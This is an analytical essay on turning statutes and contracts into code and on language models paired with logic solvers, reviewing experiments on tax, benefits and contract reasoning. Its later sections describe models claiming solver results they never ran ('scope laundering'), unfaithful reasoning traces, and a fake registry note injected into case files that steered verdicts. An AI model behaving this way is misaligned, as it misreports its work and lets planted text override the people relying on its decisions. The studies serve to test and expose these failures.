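A household with an income of €64,000 has two children, Ana and Ben, and Ben has a disability. The programmer encodes Article 1 as the general rule and Articles 2 and 3 as exceptions to it. Only the exception in Article 2 applies to Ana, so the payment for her is €50. Both exceptions apply to Ben, so the program stops with a conflict.

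The program is right to stop, because the statute does not settle which article prevails. If Article 3 is an exception to Article 2, the household gets €150 for Ben. If Article 2 is an exception to Article 3, it gets €50. It is also possible to read Article 2 as halving every payment, in which case it gets €75. Suppose the agency chooses €150 and the programmer changes one line to make Article 3 an exception to Article 2. A readable trace of the calculation would then be:

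```
Ana
    Article 1 sets the payment at €100.
    Article 2 applies, because €64,000 is above €60,000.
    Article 3 does not apply. The record shows no disability.
    Payment: €50

Ben
    Article 1 sets the payment at €100.
    Article 2 applies, because €64,000 is above €60,000.
    Article 3 applies and overrides Article 2.
    Payment: €150

Household total: €200 a month
```

The program passes the intervention test because deleting Ben's disability from the record lowers his payment to €50 and the total to €100, as the trace implies. But it would also have passed if it had encoded either of the other readings, with a total of €100 or €125. The trace shows the parents that Article 3 overrides Article 2, but not why the agency read the statute that way.

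An ordinary program might have hidden the conflict between the rules. If the programmer had put the income check first and made the program apply the first rule that fits, it would have paid €50 for Ben without reporting any conflict, and the order of two lines of code would have decided a legal question without anyone noticing it.

### Published code in France

France has published an unusually large amount of its official code. Etalab's *calculette-impots-m-source-code* (2017) is a public copy of the source code for calculating income tax, supplied by the tax authority and last updated in 2020. The code is written in M, a language the authority developed for itself.

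However, publishing code does not guarantee that outsiders can follow it. Merigoux and others had reverse-engineered the tax calculation, and the *Catala* paper describes what they found. The system dated from 1990 and, as of 2021, had 80,000 lines in the authority's own language. Another 6,000 lines, written by hand in C, directly changed tens of thousands of shared values. Merigoux and colleagues say that only the handful of experts who maintained the system could audit it. Such a system might meet the definition's two conditions if the authority published all of it, but it would do badly on the further requirement that a person can follow $h$ with reasonable effort.

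Open code lets other people find mistakes. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits in Catala, they found a discrepancy with OpenFisca and uncovered a bug in the official implementation. They found it because they had read the law independently, which would be less likely if everyone reused the official version.

### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy statute

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed people turning a statute into a program. They recruited 19 computer scientists, all advanced students or recent graduates, and six law students with professional legal experience. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. All fifteen teams had up to five hours to encode the same extract from the US Bankruptcy Code.

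The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, such as debts from fraud and money owed for child support or alimony. Student loans also survive, unless repaying them would cause the debtor "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs a separate assessment. Someone who owes child support and has a student loan still owes the child support after bankruptcy, but may no longer owe the loan.

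Only two of the fifteen programs gave correct and complete advice about all three types of debt, although the text looks easy to encode. A mixed team wrote one and a pair of computer scientists wrote the other. Several teams believed that a person could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. In one pair, a participant remarked that this didn't seem right, but both thought it was what the text meant. Other programs stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan would never learn that it might be dischargeable.

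The lawyers mostly understood the law but failed to get it into the program. The outlines or flowcharts they wrote for their partners often did not specify what to do about someone with more than one type of debt. The programmers treated the outline as final. When one law student pointed out that the program skipped a question, his partner replied that any problem must be in the outline, and they left it alone.

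In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. Merigoux and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which lawyers write specifications and programmers code them without rereading the statute.

In the mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student read passages from court decisions aloud, asked how each file of the program worked, and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code. Only one team in each group succeeded, so the experiment cannot show whether adding a lawyer helps.

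The teams also had to deal with "undue hardship", which the statute does not define. Most federal appeal courts require debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The other courts consider all the circumstances. None of the nine teams without a lawyer recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out, which meant that no student loan could be discharged.

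All six law students recognised the ambiguity, but five of their teams resolved it by writing a stricter test than the one courts apply. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have discharged the loans of people above it. One program asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or minimal necessities, but judges have allowed debtors more than that, including a little recreation, such as watching television or keeping a pet. One law student said the team had to narrow vague terms because "we won't be able to code it".

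We know this explanation only because Escher and colleagues recorded the sessions. The finished program contains the poverty line but not the reason for choosing it. If a court used the program, a debtor just above the line would receive an accurate statement of why she lost, and might reasonably assume that the poverty line came from the law.

The researchers also asked participants whether court clerks without legal training should record the program's output as the official outcome of cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists agreed, and none of the six law students did. The experiment resembles a weekend programming contest or a small charity's project more than a software project at a tax authority with years for testing, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to large professional projects. But the mistakes about combining debts did not come from vague law, so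 choosing only precise statutes would not have prevented them.

### Three coders and one copyright statute

People with legal training can also encode the same statute differently. In late 2020, Australian researchers asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the country's Copyright Act. The assistants used a language based on *defeasible rules*, whose conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, the program reaches no conclusion.

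In the first week, the assistants worked on four exceptions to copyright, including research and parody, without contacting each other. In the second, they encoded three different sections after meeting for two hours to agree on the basic terms, such as "is a literary work". The researchers then measured how many terms and rules each pair of assistants had in common, as a share of the average number the two had written. They repeated the measurement after removing differences in spelling, tense and format.

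| | Terms in common | Terms after tidying | Rules in common | Rules after tidying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no contact | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, after agreeing terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

These figures compare the text of the programs, not their verdicts, so they do not show that the programs would have decided nearly every case differently. One assistant might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another might write it as two, with the same effect. The improvement after the meeting may not be typical, because there were only three assistants and the two weeks covered different sections.

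Some differences concerned the law. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another treated research and study as two. An Australian court had considered them separately, which favours the second approach. The Act also lists matters that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether a use is fair, but one assistant encoded these without marking them as mandatory.

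Agreeing on terms in advance makes it easier to combine several people's work, which matters for long statutes because, anecdotally, a proficient coder manages only four or five pages a day. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) test a more systematic method. But a shared list of terms also removes some of the disagreements that would have shown where the statute can be read in more than one way. If the three assistants had first agreed to treat "research or study" as one condition, their programs would have matched and nobody would have had reason to look up the court's decision.

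### Colorado's benefits system

The Colorado Benefits Management System, launched in September 2004, made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations about health cover, food stamps and welfare, according to Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008). Citron attributes many of these errors to programmers who had mistranslated hundreds of rules. State employees had encoded the rules in tables, and a private company, EDS, had built the engine that applied them.

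Some of the rules had no source in law. Escher and colleagues mention that the system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appears in no statute or administrative guidance. Other errors may come from leaving out parts of the law. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps but made six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which in turn referred to more. Citron warns that a programmer might be tempted to encode the three-month limit and omit the exceptions, though she doesn't claim that this happened in Colorado. In a file laid out like Catala's, a missing exception would at least be easy to see, because the paragraph of law that states it would have no code underneath.

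Before the launch, about 2.93 per cent of Colorado's food stamp decisions were wrong. In 2005, the figure was 7.42 per cent, compared with 5.48 per cent nationally. Bad code was probably not the only cause. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), county workers could need 80 screens to process one moderately complex application, and had to copy data by hand from one part of the system to another. In 2008, the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million because of errors in processing food assistance.

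In the definition, mistakes in copying data affect the record $r$, and mistranslated rules affect $h$. A family that lost its food stamps needed to know which had gone wrong, because a payslip can correct a wrong income but not a wrong rule. Even after years of repairs, people could not readily find out, because the system kept no trail of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. The system applied explicit rules mechanically but did not meet the definition, since the state published neither the rules as encoded nor the record.

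Citron argues that the programmers were in effect making policy. The law often requires an agency to ask for public comment before it changes a rule that affects many people, but Colorado's programmers changed hundreds of rules without anyone outside knowing. A misreading in code also affects everyone to whom the rule applies, not just the people whose cases one official handles. Citron adds that the wrong rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had not been so large.

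### Choices that the trace leaves out

Publishing the code and a trace for each decision would have helped Colorado's claimants a great deal. The trace would have accurately shown the rule the system applied, even where that rule was wrong. A claimant's lawyer could then have pointed to the question about beggars and asked which law it came from.

The code does not show how a rule came to be in it. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on encoding the European Union's data protection law, point out that translating a legal text into logic may involve interpreting it before any case arises. Lawyers need to check the result, but few of them know the notation. A judge who interprets an unclear statute normally gives reasons for the reading, and the losing party can attack them on appeal. A programmer who encodes the same statute need not give reasons, and may not notice that it is unclear.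 *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers put wrong rules into benefits systems more often by mistake or inattention than deliberately. When a rule is wrong by accident, the programmer has no reason for it that could be disclosed.

When an agency deliberately chooses one reading of a paragraph, it could record beside the paragraph and its code what was unclear, which readings it considered, who chose between them and why. For the child benefit, the note might explain that the legislature added Article 3 to cover the cost of caring for a disabled child, a cost that does not fall as income rises. Ben's parents could then understand the choice, and a family that fared worse under it could challenge it.

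Such a note would not be faithful by construction, however, because no published rule computes the reading from the note. An agency could choose the cheapest reading and then write a better-sounding justification, much as Hutcheson decided by hunch and found reasons later. This applies whether a person or a language model writes the code. The program guarantees only that everyone gets the same reading and can see what it is.

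An agency could find the choices that nobody noticed by having two teams encode the statute separately, then running the same cases through both programs. Any difference in the verdicts would reveal either a bug or an unsettled question of law. Agreement would be less informative, because teams can independently make the same mistake, as several did about fraud and student loans in the bankruptcy experiment.

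## Language models that translate and solvers that decide

Trained people can take weeks to encode a long statute by hand, and someone must then encode the facts of each case. A language model can draft both in minutes. In the systems described here, a model translates ordinary text into formal rules and facts, and a solver works out what follows from them. If the verdict is whatever the solver returns, the formal text is the record $r$ and the solver is $h$. The language model is part of $g$, so its mistakes are errors in $g$.

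### One widow's tax bill

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, built a set of test cases called SARA. They took nine sections of the US tax code and removed very specific provisions, such as those on employing sailors. They wrote 276 short cases about whether a provision applies and 100 about how much tax someone owes.

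Holzenberger and colleagues also encoded the statutes and every case in Prolog by hand. The sentence "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" became four facts: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it began on that date. A question about Alice's tax for 2017 became the query `tax(alice,2017,Amount)`, and Prolog filled in the amount. The Prolog program answered every case correctly, but they warn that writing such rules takes experts and that a small mistake can make the answer wrong.

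In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) had language models do the encoding. Their system, SOLAR, translates the statutes once into a fixed vocabulary, a set of rules and a Python function that does the arithmetic. For each new case, a model records the facts in that vocabulary.

In one SARA case, Alice and Bob married in 1998 and had a son, Charlie. Bob died on 1 January 2017. In 2019, Charlie lives in the house that Alice maintains, and she has an income of $236,422 and takes the standard deduction. SOLAR works out her tax for 2019 as follows:

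1. A language model records that Alice is a married individual, that her spouse Bob is dead, that she claims Charlie as a dependent and maintains a household for him, and that her income is $236,422.
2. A solver applies the rules and derives that Alice is a "surviving spouse", a status that lets a widow pay tax at the rates for married couples.
3. The Python function subtracts the standard deduction of $24,000, which leaves $212,422.
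4. It applies the tax bands. At this level the tax is $35,928.50 plus 36 per cent of everything above $140,000, so Alice owes $62,000.42.

The answer is right, but the record wrongly lists Alice as a married individual in 2019, when Bob's death had already ended the marriage. The mistake made no difference here because surviving spouses and married couples pay the same rates, but it could matter in an intervention test. If a tester deleted the household from the record, Alice would stop being a surviving spouse, yet the function might keep using the couples' rates because the record still listed her as married.

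The rule also looks incomplete. As Sadowski and Chudziak describe the inference, it uses only the facts that Alice's spouse is dead and that she maintains a household for a dependent. The tax code also requires the spouse to have died in one of the two previous tax years. Bob's death was just recent enough, but if he had died in 2010, a rule with only those two conditions would still have given Alice the lower rates. A tax lawyer could find both problems by reading the record and the rule, but not by checking the answer alone.

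### One hundred tax cases

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared three ways of answering SARA's 100 tax questions:

- **Model alone.** The model reads the statutes and the case and states the tax.
- **Solver.** The model writes a Prolog program with the rules and facts it needs, and Prolog runs it. If the program fails or takes longer than ten seconds, the system gives no answer.
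- **Solver with expert statutes.** The system uses the hand-written Prolog version of the statutes, so the model only has to encode the facts. It also sees the five most similar cases with their correct encodings.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true amount to the nearest dollar.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Model alone | 56 | 44 | 0 |
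| o3 | Solver | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Solver with expert statutes | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Model alone | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Solver | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Solver with expert statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model alone | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Solver | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Solver with expert statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Model alone | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Solver | 38 | 10 | 52 |
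| DeepSeek-R1 | Solver with expert statutes | 40 | 16 | 44 |

The solver helped o3 a great deal. GPT-5 gave fewer correct answers with the solver than without it, mainly because a third of its programs produced no result. When a program did produce a result, it was correct 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-5 alone. These are 2025 models, and later ones probably write fewer broken programs. For GPT-5, the benefit of the solver was mostly that each answer came with a program someone could inspect, and that some bad translations could be detected because they failed.

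Whether that is worth 23 correct answers depends on what a mistake costs. Jurayj and colleagues charged $270 for each refusal (what the average American spends on filing taxes), the full amount of any overpayment, and a 20 per cent penalty on large underpayments. By this formula, GPT-5's average cost per case fell from $299 alone to $123 with the solver, although the margin of error on the $299 is nearly as large. Unlike a tax authority, the formula also charges nothing for an underpayment of less than $5,000.

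GPT-4.1 answered 87 cases correctly when given statutes encoded by experts, up from 39 without them. These hand-written rules give the right answer to every case when the facts are encoded properly, so the remaining errors must come from how the facts were encoded. Some of the improvement is probably due to the worked examples. Holzenberger and colleagues made the tax cases by mixing pairs of earlier cases, so a new case is likely to closely resemble some of the other 99. An ordinary taxpayer's case would have fewer close matches. Holzenberger and colleagues also edited SARA's statutes to remove ambiguity, which makes them easier to translate than the real tax code.

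Expert statutes also apply the same encoding of the law to every taxpayer, an advantage the table does not show. When the model writes the whole program, it translates the law separately for each taxpayer, so two people with identical facts could owe different amounts because the model encoded a deduction differently. Both would receive faithful reasons, even though their programs applied different rules.

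A model that can write any program can also write one that ignores the law. It could work out a figure informally and write a one-line program stating that Alice owes $62,000. Prolog would return $62,000, but the published reasons would contain no legal reasoning. An agency could prevent this by fixing the rules in advance and accepting only facts in an approved vocabulary from the model. The hand-written version of SARA needs only 61 basic terms, such as marriage, residence and payment.

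### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

SOLAR, which uses a fixed vocabulary, made some models more accurate and others less. It raised the average accuracy of models without extended reasoning from 18.8 to 76.4 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent when the same models wrote a Python program for each case. But accuracy fell from 91.7 to 87.5 per cent for o4-mini, a reasoning model, and from 82.3 to 77.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because Sadowski and Chudziak used 96 of the cases and counted any answer within 10 per cent of the true one as correct, which would include $56,000 for Alice.

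Some of SOLAR's errors came from gaps in its vocabulary. In one case, Alice earned $33,408 and had four itemised deductions totalling $9,582. The vocabulary had no term for itemised deductions, so the model recorded her income and unmarried status but left the deductions out, and SOLAR overestimated her tax. In other cases, a couple filed jointly, and the model recorded that both were married but not that they were married to each other. The function needed that link to add their incomes together, but nothing in the vocabulary indicated that the model should include it.

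A model answering alone can use the deductions because they are in the text it reads. In SOLAR, they cannot affect the result if the record omits them, because the definition's second condition lets the file influence the verdict only through the record. This condition excludes irrelevant facts, but also relevant ones that nobody thought to define a term for.

### Benefit rules and a manual

The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes experiments at Georgetown University that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to turn American benefits policy into code. In one experiment, the researchers wrote a template of the rules for food stamps, with entries such as the income limit for each household size, and asked the model to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Relying on its training alone, the model got every income and asset limit wrong. When software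 also supplied passages from official policy documents, it got nearly all the values right. One exception was how long Georgia approves a household for food stamps. The document collection lacked the relevant passage, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving the entry blank.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the correct passage from Georgia's manual and asked it to write a program that decides whether an applicant must register for work. They tried a simple request, detailed instructions, and a step-by-step approach that went from summary to outline to code. Only the detailed instructions produced a program that was even partly correct, and the step-by-step program did not run.

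Filling in the template was easier than writing the program because people had already decided which rules there were and what kind of value each needed. To write the program, the model had to work out how the exemptions fitted together. When a program gave a wrong result, the researchers also found it hard to tell whether the model had misread the policy or had understood it and coded it badly. They had no test cases written by policy experts, which might have helped them tell the difference.

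### Translating a contract once

Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, report the best results for this kind of system. Both work for Delos AI, the company behind the system they describe. A language model translates each contract once into a graph of rules, and a person reviews the translation. A deterministic engine then applies the graph to each invoice or claim.

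In a test of 400 synthetic events under four real agreements, the system answered 99.5 per cent correctly. GPT-5.2, the best of the models that read the whole contract afresh for each event, scored 82.8 per cent. Most of the difference came from a logistics contract with 76 branches and price bands, where the system scored 98 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 46 per cent. The models used the wrong category, for example by charging a heavy shipment at the rate for a light one, more often than they made arithmetic mistakes, which were rare.

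The 99.5 per cent does not measure how well a language model translates contracts. The company was already using the system for these four agreements, and it requires human review before use. The paper gives no error rate for the translation step. Sójka and Kowalczyk acknowledge that the other models might have done better if they had received only the relevant clauses. The test events came from a generator that kept to valid inputs, so they included few of the malformed invoices and odd sequences of amendments that a real billing department sees.

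Translating the contract once gives every customer the same reading of it, including any mistakes in that reading. In the logistics contract, one rate covers shipments of up to 0.5 ton and another covers those between 0.5 and 0.75 ton. The contract does not specify which rate applies to a shipment of exactly 0.5 ton, but the translation must assign it to one band because the engine does not allow price bands to overlap.

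A small language model, gpt-5-mini, chooses which clause to apply and passes the facts to the engine. Both of the system's errors came from this step. The model chose the wrong clause once and left out some of the facts once. After the engine has finished, the same model rewrites the trace as the answer that the user reads. Only the trace is faithful by construction, so a customer who disputes a bill should be able to see it.

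### Inferences that need something unsaid

Unlike tax bands and price tables, which contain nearly everything a solver needs, most contract language leaves out necessary information. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Know Your Limits* when they applied a solver to confidentiality agreements. They started from ContractNLI, a public dataset based on 607 real agreements. Each example pairs contract text with a statement and is labelled by whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

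The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled a subset by a stricter standard. Under that standard, the text supports a statement only if the text cannot be true while the statement is false, which is the test a solver applies. The text contradicts a statement only if the two cannot both be true, and any other statement is neutral.

Under this standard, 71 examples changed from "supports" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicts" to "neutral". Only 18 changed from "neutral" to another label. (The paper gives the number of relabelled examples as 400, but its table adds up to 500.) In one example, the contract lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose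 of the disclosure, which it might not do if, for example, the parties settled the purpose over the phone.

Another neutral label is harder to accept. The contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and the statement is that confidential information may include things said aloud. Wang and colleagues label this neutral because it follows only if one assumes that speech is a way of disclosing information. No lawyer would bother to state that assumption, but in a formal translation "said aloud" and "disclosed in any form" are unrelated symbols until a rule connects them, so the solver cannot draw the conclusion without that rule.

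People also found it hard to tell whether the text supported a statement or was neutral. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about this distinction. A logician settled the disagreements. The researchers then added variants in which the statement no longer needed the missing assumption, which brought the total to 610 examples.

The researchers tested five models in four ways. The first two columns below show the models' own answers, with short and then with structured instructions. For the third column, each model translated the text into logic and then gave the answer it said followed. For the fourth, they ran the translation through Z3, a widely used solver.

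| Model | Alone, short instructions | Alone, structured instructions | Model answers from its translation | Solver answers from the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

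Always choosing the most common label would score 48 per cent. On their own, the models tended to find support where the text was neutral, which means they supplied the missing assumptions themselves. The solver more often made the opposite mistake.

On these figures, every model did better when it gave the answer itself than when the solver did. But the solver's scores count a program as wrong if it still failed to run after three attempts at repair, which happened in 23.6 per cent of DeepSeek's examples and 6.1 per cent of GPT-OSS's. If we leave those out, GPT-OSS's solver score rises to about 64 per cent, almost the same as its own 65.3. Claude's programs all ran in the end, but its solver score of 74.5 implies that 25.5 per cent of the answers were wrong, while the paper's breakdown of the solver's mistakes adds up to only 12 per cent. If the breakdown is right, the solver did better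 than Claude's own answers.

### Claiming a result the solver did not give

For the third column, the models were instructed to classify the statement by running the solver. They wrote solver code and reported a classification without running the code. When Wang and colleagues ran it, they found that the models had often reported that the contract supported or contradicted the statement when the solver's result was neutral. The researchers call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen. Qwen's rate was 28.6 per cent without the examples where its input to the solver was invalid.

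Some of these answers were correct. A model could infer that speech is a way of disclosing information, leave this out of its translation, and still report that the contract covers speech. A lawyer might well agree with that conclusion, but the formal proof that supposedly produced it does not exist, and the reader cannot tell this from the answer. This kind of post-hoc explanation is particularly misleading because people trust a solver's result more than a model's own answer.

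The opposite mistake was much rarer. In 0.7 to 4.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the solver correctly found support or a contradiction and the model missed it.

An agency can easily rule out false claims of this kind by having ordinary software run the solver and copy the result into the decision, rather than letting a language model report it. Jurayj and colleagues' system takes its answer from Prolog in this way, so they can guarantee that the program shows how the system reached its decision.

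### What the solver guarantees

A correctly working solver guarantees that its result follows from the formal statements it received. Anyone can confirm this by rerunning the statements or using another solver. The solver does not guarantee that the statements match the original text. One contract in Wang and colleagues' data requires each party to return all materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient may keep some confidential information afterwards. The model's translation added rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the agreement, none of which were in the text.

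Human encoders also produce different versions of the same statute, as the Australian copyright experiment showed. Models differ from them mainly in speed. A model can encode every file separately, so an agency might have thousands of translations that no person has read.

### Checking the translation

The simplest check is to give no answer when the program does not run. This catches broken code, but 15 of o3's programs for the tax cases ran without crashing and computed the wrong tax.

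Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only if two separate runs agreed. With two programs from o3, wrong answers fell from 15 to 9, and correct ones from 75 to 65. Only one combination produced no wrong answers. It required GPT-4.1's direct answer to match the one it reached with expert statutes, and it gave 47 correct answers and no answer in the other 53 cases. Even a system with a true error rate of 6 per cent would give 47 correct answers in a row about one time in twenty. Agreement is also weak evidence against a misreading the model makes every time.

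Software can check the form of a translation. The Delos system rejects overlapping price bands and text where a number should be, and it runs the translated clause on invented examples to see whether the results fit the contract. But a language model generates those examples from the same clause. If the model reads "between 0.5 and 0.75 ton" as including exactly half a ton, its examples may well reflect the same reading.

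Another method translates the formal version back and checks whether the meaning has changed. Wang and colleagues point out that this can detect a translation that no longer matches the text, but it does not settle which unstated assumptions are justified. They propose using the solver for that. When the result is neutral, the solver can search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result, and a lawyer can then accept or reject them. In the example about permitted purposes, the lawyer would only need to decide whether the agreement states the purpose for which the information was disclosed.

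This check seems the most promising, although Wang and colleagues have not yet tested it with lawyers. It would put the assumption into the record, where the other party could dispute it, and the lawyer would not have to read pages of logic. However, it only finds missing assumptions. It would not remove the invented rules in the contract about returning materials, so someone would still have to compare each formal statement with the text.

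The lawyer, like the judge with her checklist, could answer with a preferred winner in mind, so it would be safer to ask someone who does not know which side the answer would help.

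## Verdicts drawn from a language model's written reasoning

A solver is little help when a dispute turns on whether a warning was adequate or an excuse believable, because nobody can write rules that settle such questions in advance. A language model will answer them anyway, and it can write pages of reasoning first. Whether that reasoning is the decision procedure depends on what the step that produces the verdict is able to read. There are three common designs:

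- **Single run.** The model reads the case file, writes a reasoning trace and then writes the verdict.
- **Checklist.** The model fills in a form, such as "delivered: yes; used: yes; had broken off dealings: no", and a published scoring rule is meant to fix the verdict. Either the model or an ordinary program applies the rule.
- **Separate reader.** One model reads the file and writes the trace. A second step receives the trace, and nothing else about the case, and works out the verdict.

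In a single run, the file is still in the model's input when it writes the verdict, so the verdict is $h(x, r)$, not $h(r)$. The same is true if the model scores its own checklist. The model might rely only on what it has written, but the design does not ensure this, so someone has to test whether it does. If a program scores the checklist, or if the reader gets only the trace, anything in the ice customer's letters must appear in the record before it can affect the verdict.

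### One model, one run

A very small model can illustrate how the experiments test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, a model sees a problem such as 2 × 9 − 19, writes the intermediate step 18 − 19, and then writes the answer, which is 96 because numbers wrap around at 97. If a tester changes the 18 to 30, a model that relies on its written step should answer 11, but one that skips the step will still answer 96.

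When the training examples contained no errors, the models learned to rely on the written step, even though skipping it would have been just as accurate. When enough of the written steps were wrong, the models learned to ignore them and work out the answer from the original problem. If the legal realists were right that the stated grounds of judicial opinions often do not determine the outcome, those opinions may resemble the faulty examples. A model trained on them could learn to predict the result from the facts while still writing the customary reasons. This is speculative, since the models in the experiment had three layers and did only arithmetic.

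In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a comparable test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and modify. For each of 7,186 questions, another model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. To pass, the model had to respond to the planted argument by changing its answer or the position taken in its reasoning. Its reasoning and answer also had to agree, both with and without the planted argument, unless it openly explained a change of position.

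Only 50.3 per cent of the results passed. In most failures, the model changed its position without explanation, for example by dropping the planted argument. The legal questions had the highest pass rate, 70.2 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for mathematics, but individual models' rates on them ranged from 39.6 to 91.0 per cent. The legal questions were also multiple-choice exam questions, much shorter and tidier than case files. The test seems too strict in one respect, because a model fails under the formula as written if it points out the planted mistake and returns to its original answer, which is what a good judge would do.

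Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same small models. Extra training that rewarded correct final answers lowered the pass rate from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent in one family and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent in another. They suggest that such training rewards a correct answer whether or not it follows from the reasoning. Accuracy also predicted faithfulness poorly across the models and tasks.

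Leading commercial models are harder to test this way because their providers often prevent users from editing a trace. Han and colleagues tried putting the flawed argument into the conversation instead, but the models often treated it as something the user had written. An agency that bought such a model would have the same problem unless the provider helped.

Another kind of experiment adds a hint to the question and leaves the trace unedited. In the ice dispute, the tester might add a remark that an earlier reviewer favoured the supplier. If the remark changes the verdict but the trace discusses only delivery and use, the stated reasons omit something that decided the case. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) studies undisclosed influences, and Han and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning models often give plausible but unfaithful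 explanations.

### Changing the law but not the facts

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the law it cites. They gave a model the facts of a case and asked whether Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, had been violated. They then asked the same question, on the same facts, about Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. They used seven open-weight models and four collections of cases and contracts, generally with 30 examples per model for each pair of authorities.

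| Material | What the researchers changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court cases | The area of law the model was asked about | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation in question | 43.3–50.0% |
| Excerpts from US decisions | The name of a cited case, to *Doe v. Roe* | 0.0–21.7% |

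The models, which were instructed to name an authority, named the correct one in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. That seems right, but the figures don't show how often the verdicts were independent of the law, because a model that applies both articles correctly will answer "no violation" twice if the facts violate neither.

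The researchers therefore also looked at cases in which the correct answers differ. For the confidentiality agreements, each model had only 12 such cases and changed its verdict in 50.0 to 66.7 per cent of them. A perfect model would have changed its verdict every time, but these models were right only 57.7 to 76.7 per cent of the time on the full sample. A model that applied each obligation with that accuracy, and whose mistakes were independent, would change its verdict when it got both answers right or both wrong, which would happen in roughly 51 to 64 per cent of cases. These results therefore cannot distinguish an unfaithful model from a faithful one that is bad at reading contracts.

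Replacing a precedent's name reveals even less, because the rest of the excerpt stayed the same. A lawyer might well choose the same answer with the name blanked out, and Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant.

In another test, a fake registry note in the case file told the model to find a violation. Five models gave the instructed verdict in 73.3 to 96.4 per cent of cases. Many of those verdicts would have been the same without the note, but it changed the verdict in 18.5 to 41.4 per cent of cases. This is a serious weakness in adjudication, where the parties write much of the file. A separate reader of the trace would not see the note unless the trace repeated it, but the model writing the trace would see it and could write a trace that leads to a violation.

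### Checklists that do not bind

A checklist should be easier to test than free text because a published rule fixes what each set of entries implies. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested checklists with 12 open-weight models on four tasks. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer by judging six to eight weighted statements true or false and then giving a total mark. In another, it answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a factual claim and then decides whether the claim is true. The other two tasks involve queries about a table and step-by-step records of what a short computer program does.

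If the model's own entries were wrong, the researchers corrected them, and if the entries were right, they introduced an error. They then asked the model for its decision again. In the results for the three largest models, the first figure in each cell is how often the decision matched the model's own entries. The second is how often the decisions matched the entries both before and after the edit.

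| Model | Chemistry marking | Fact-checking | Table queries | Program steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% → 64% | 81% → 59% | 47% → 35% | 60% → 43% |
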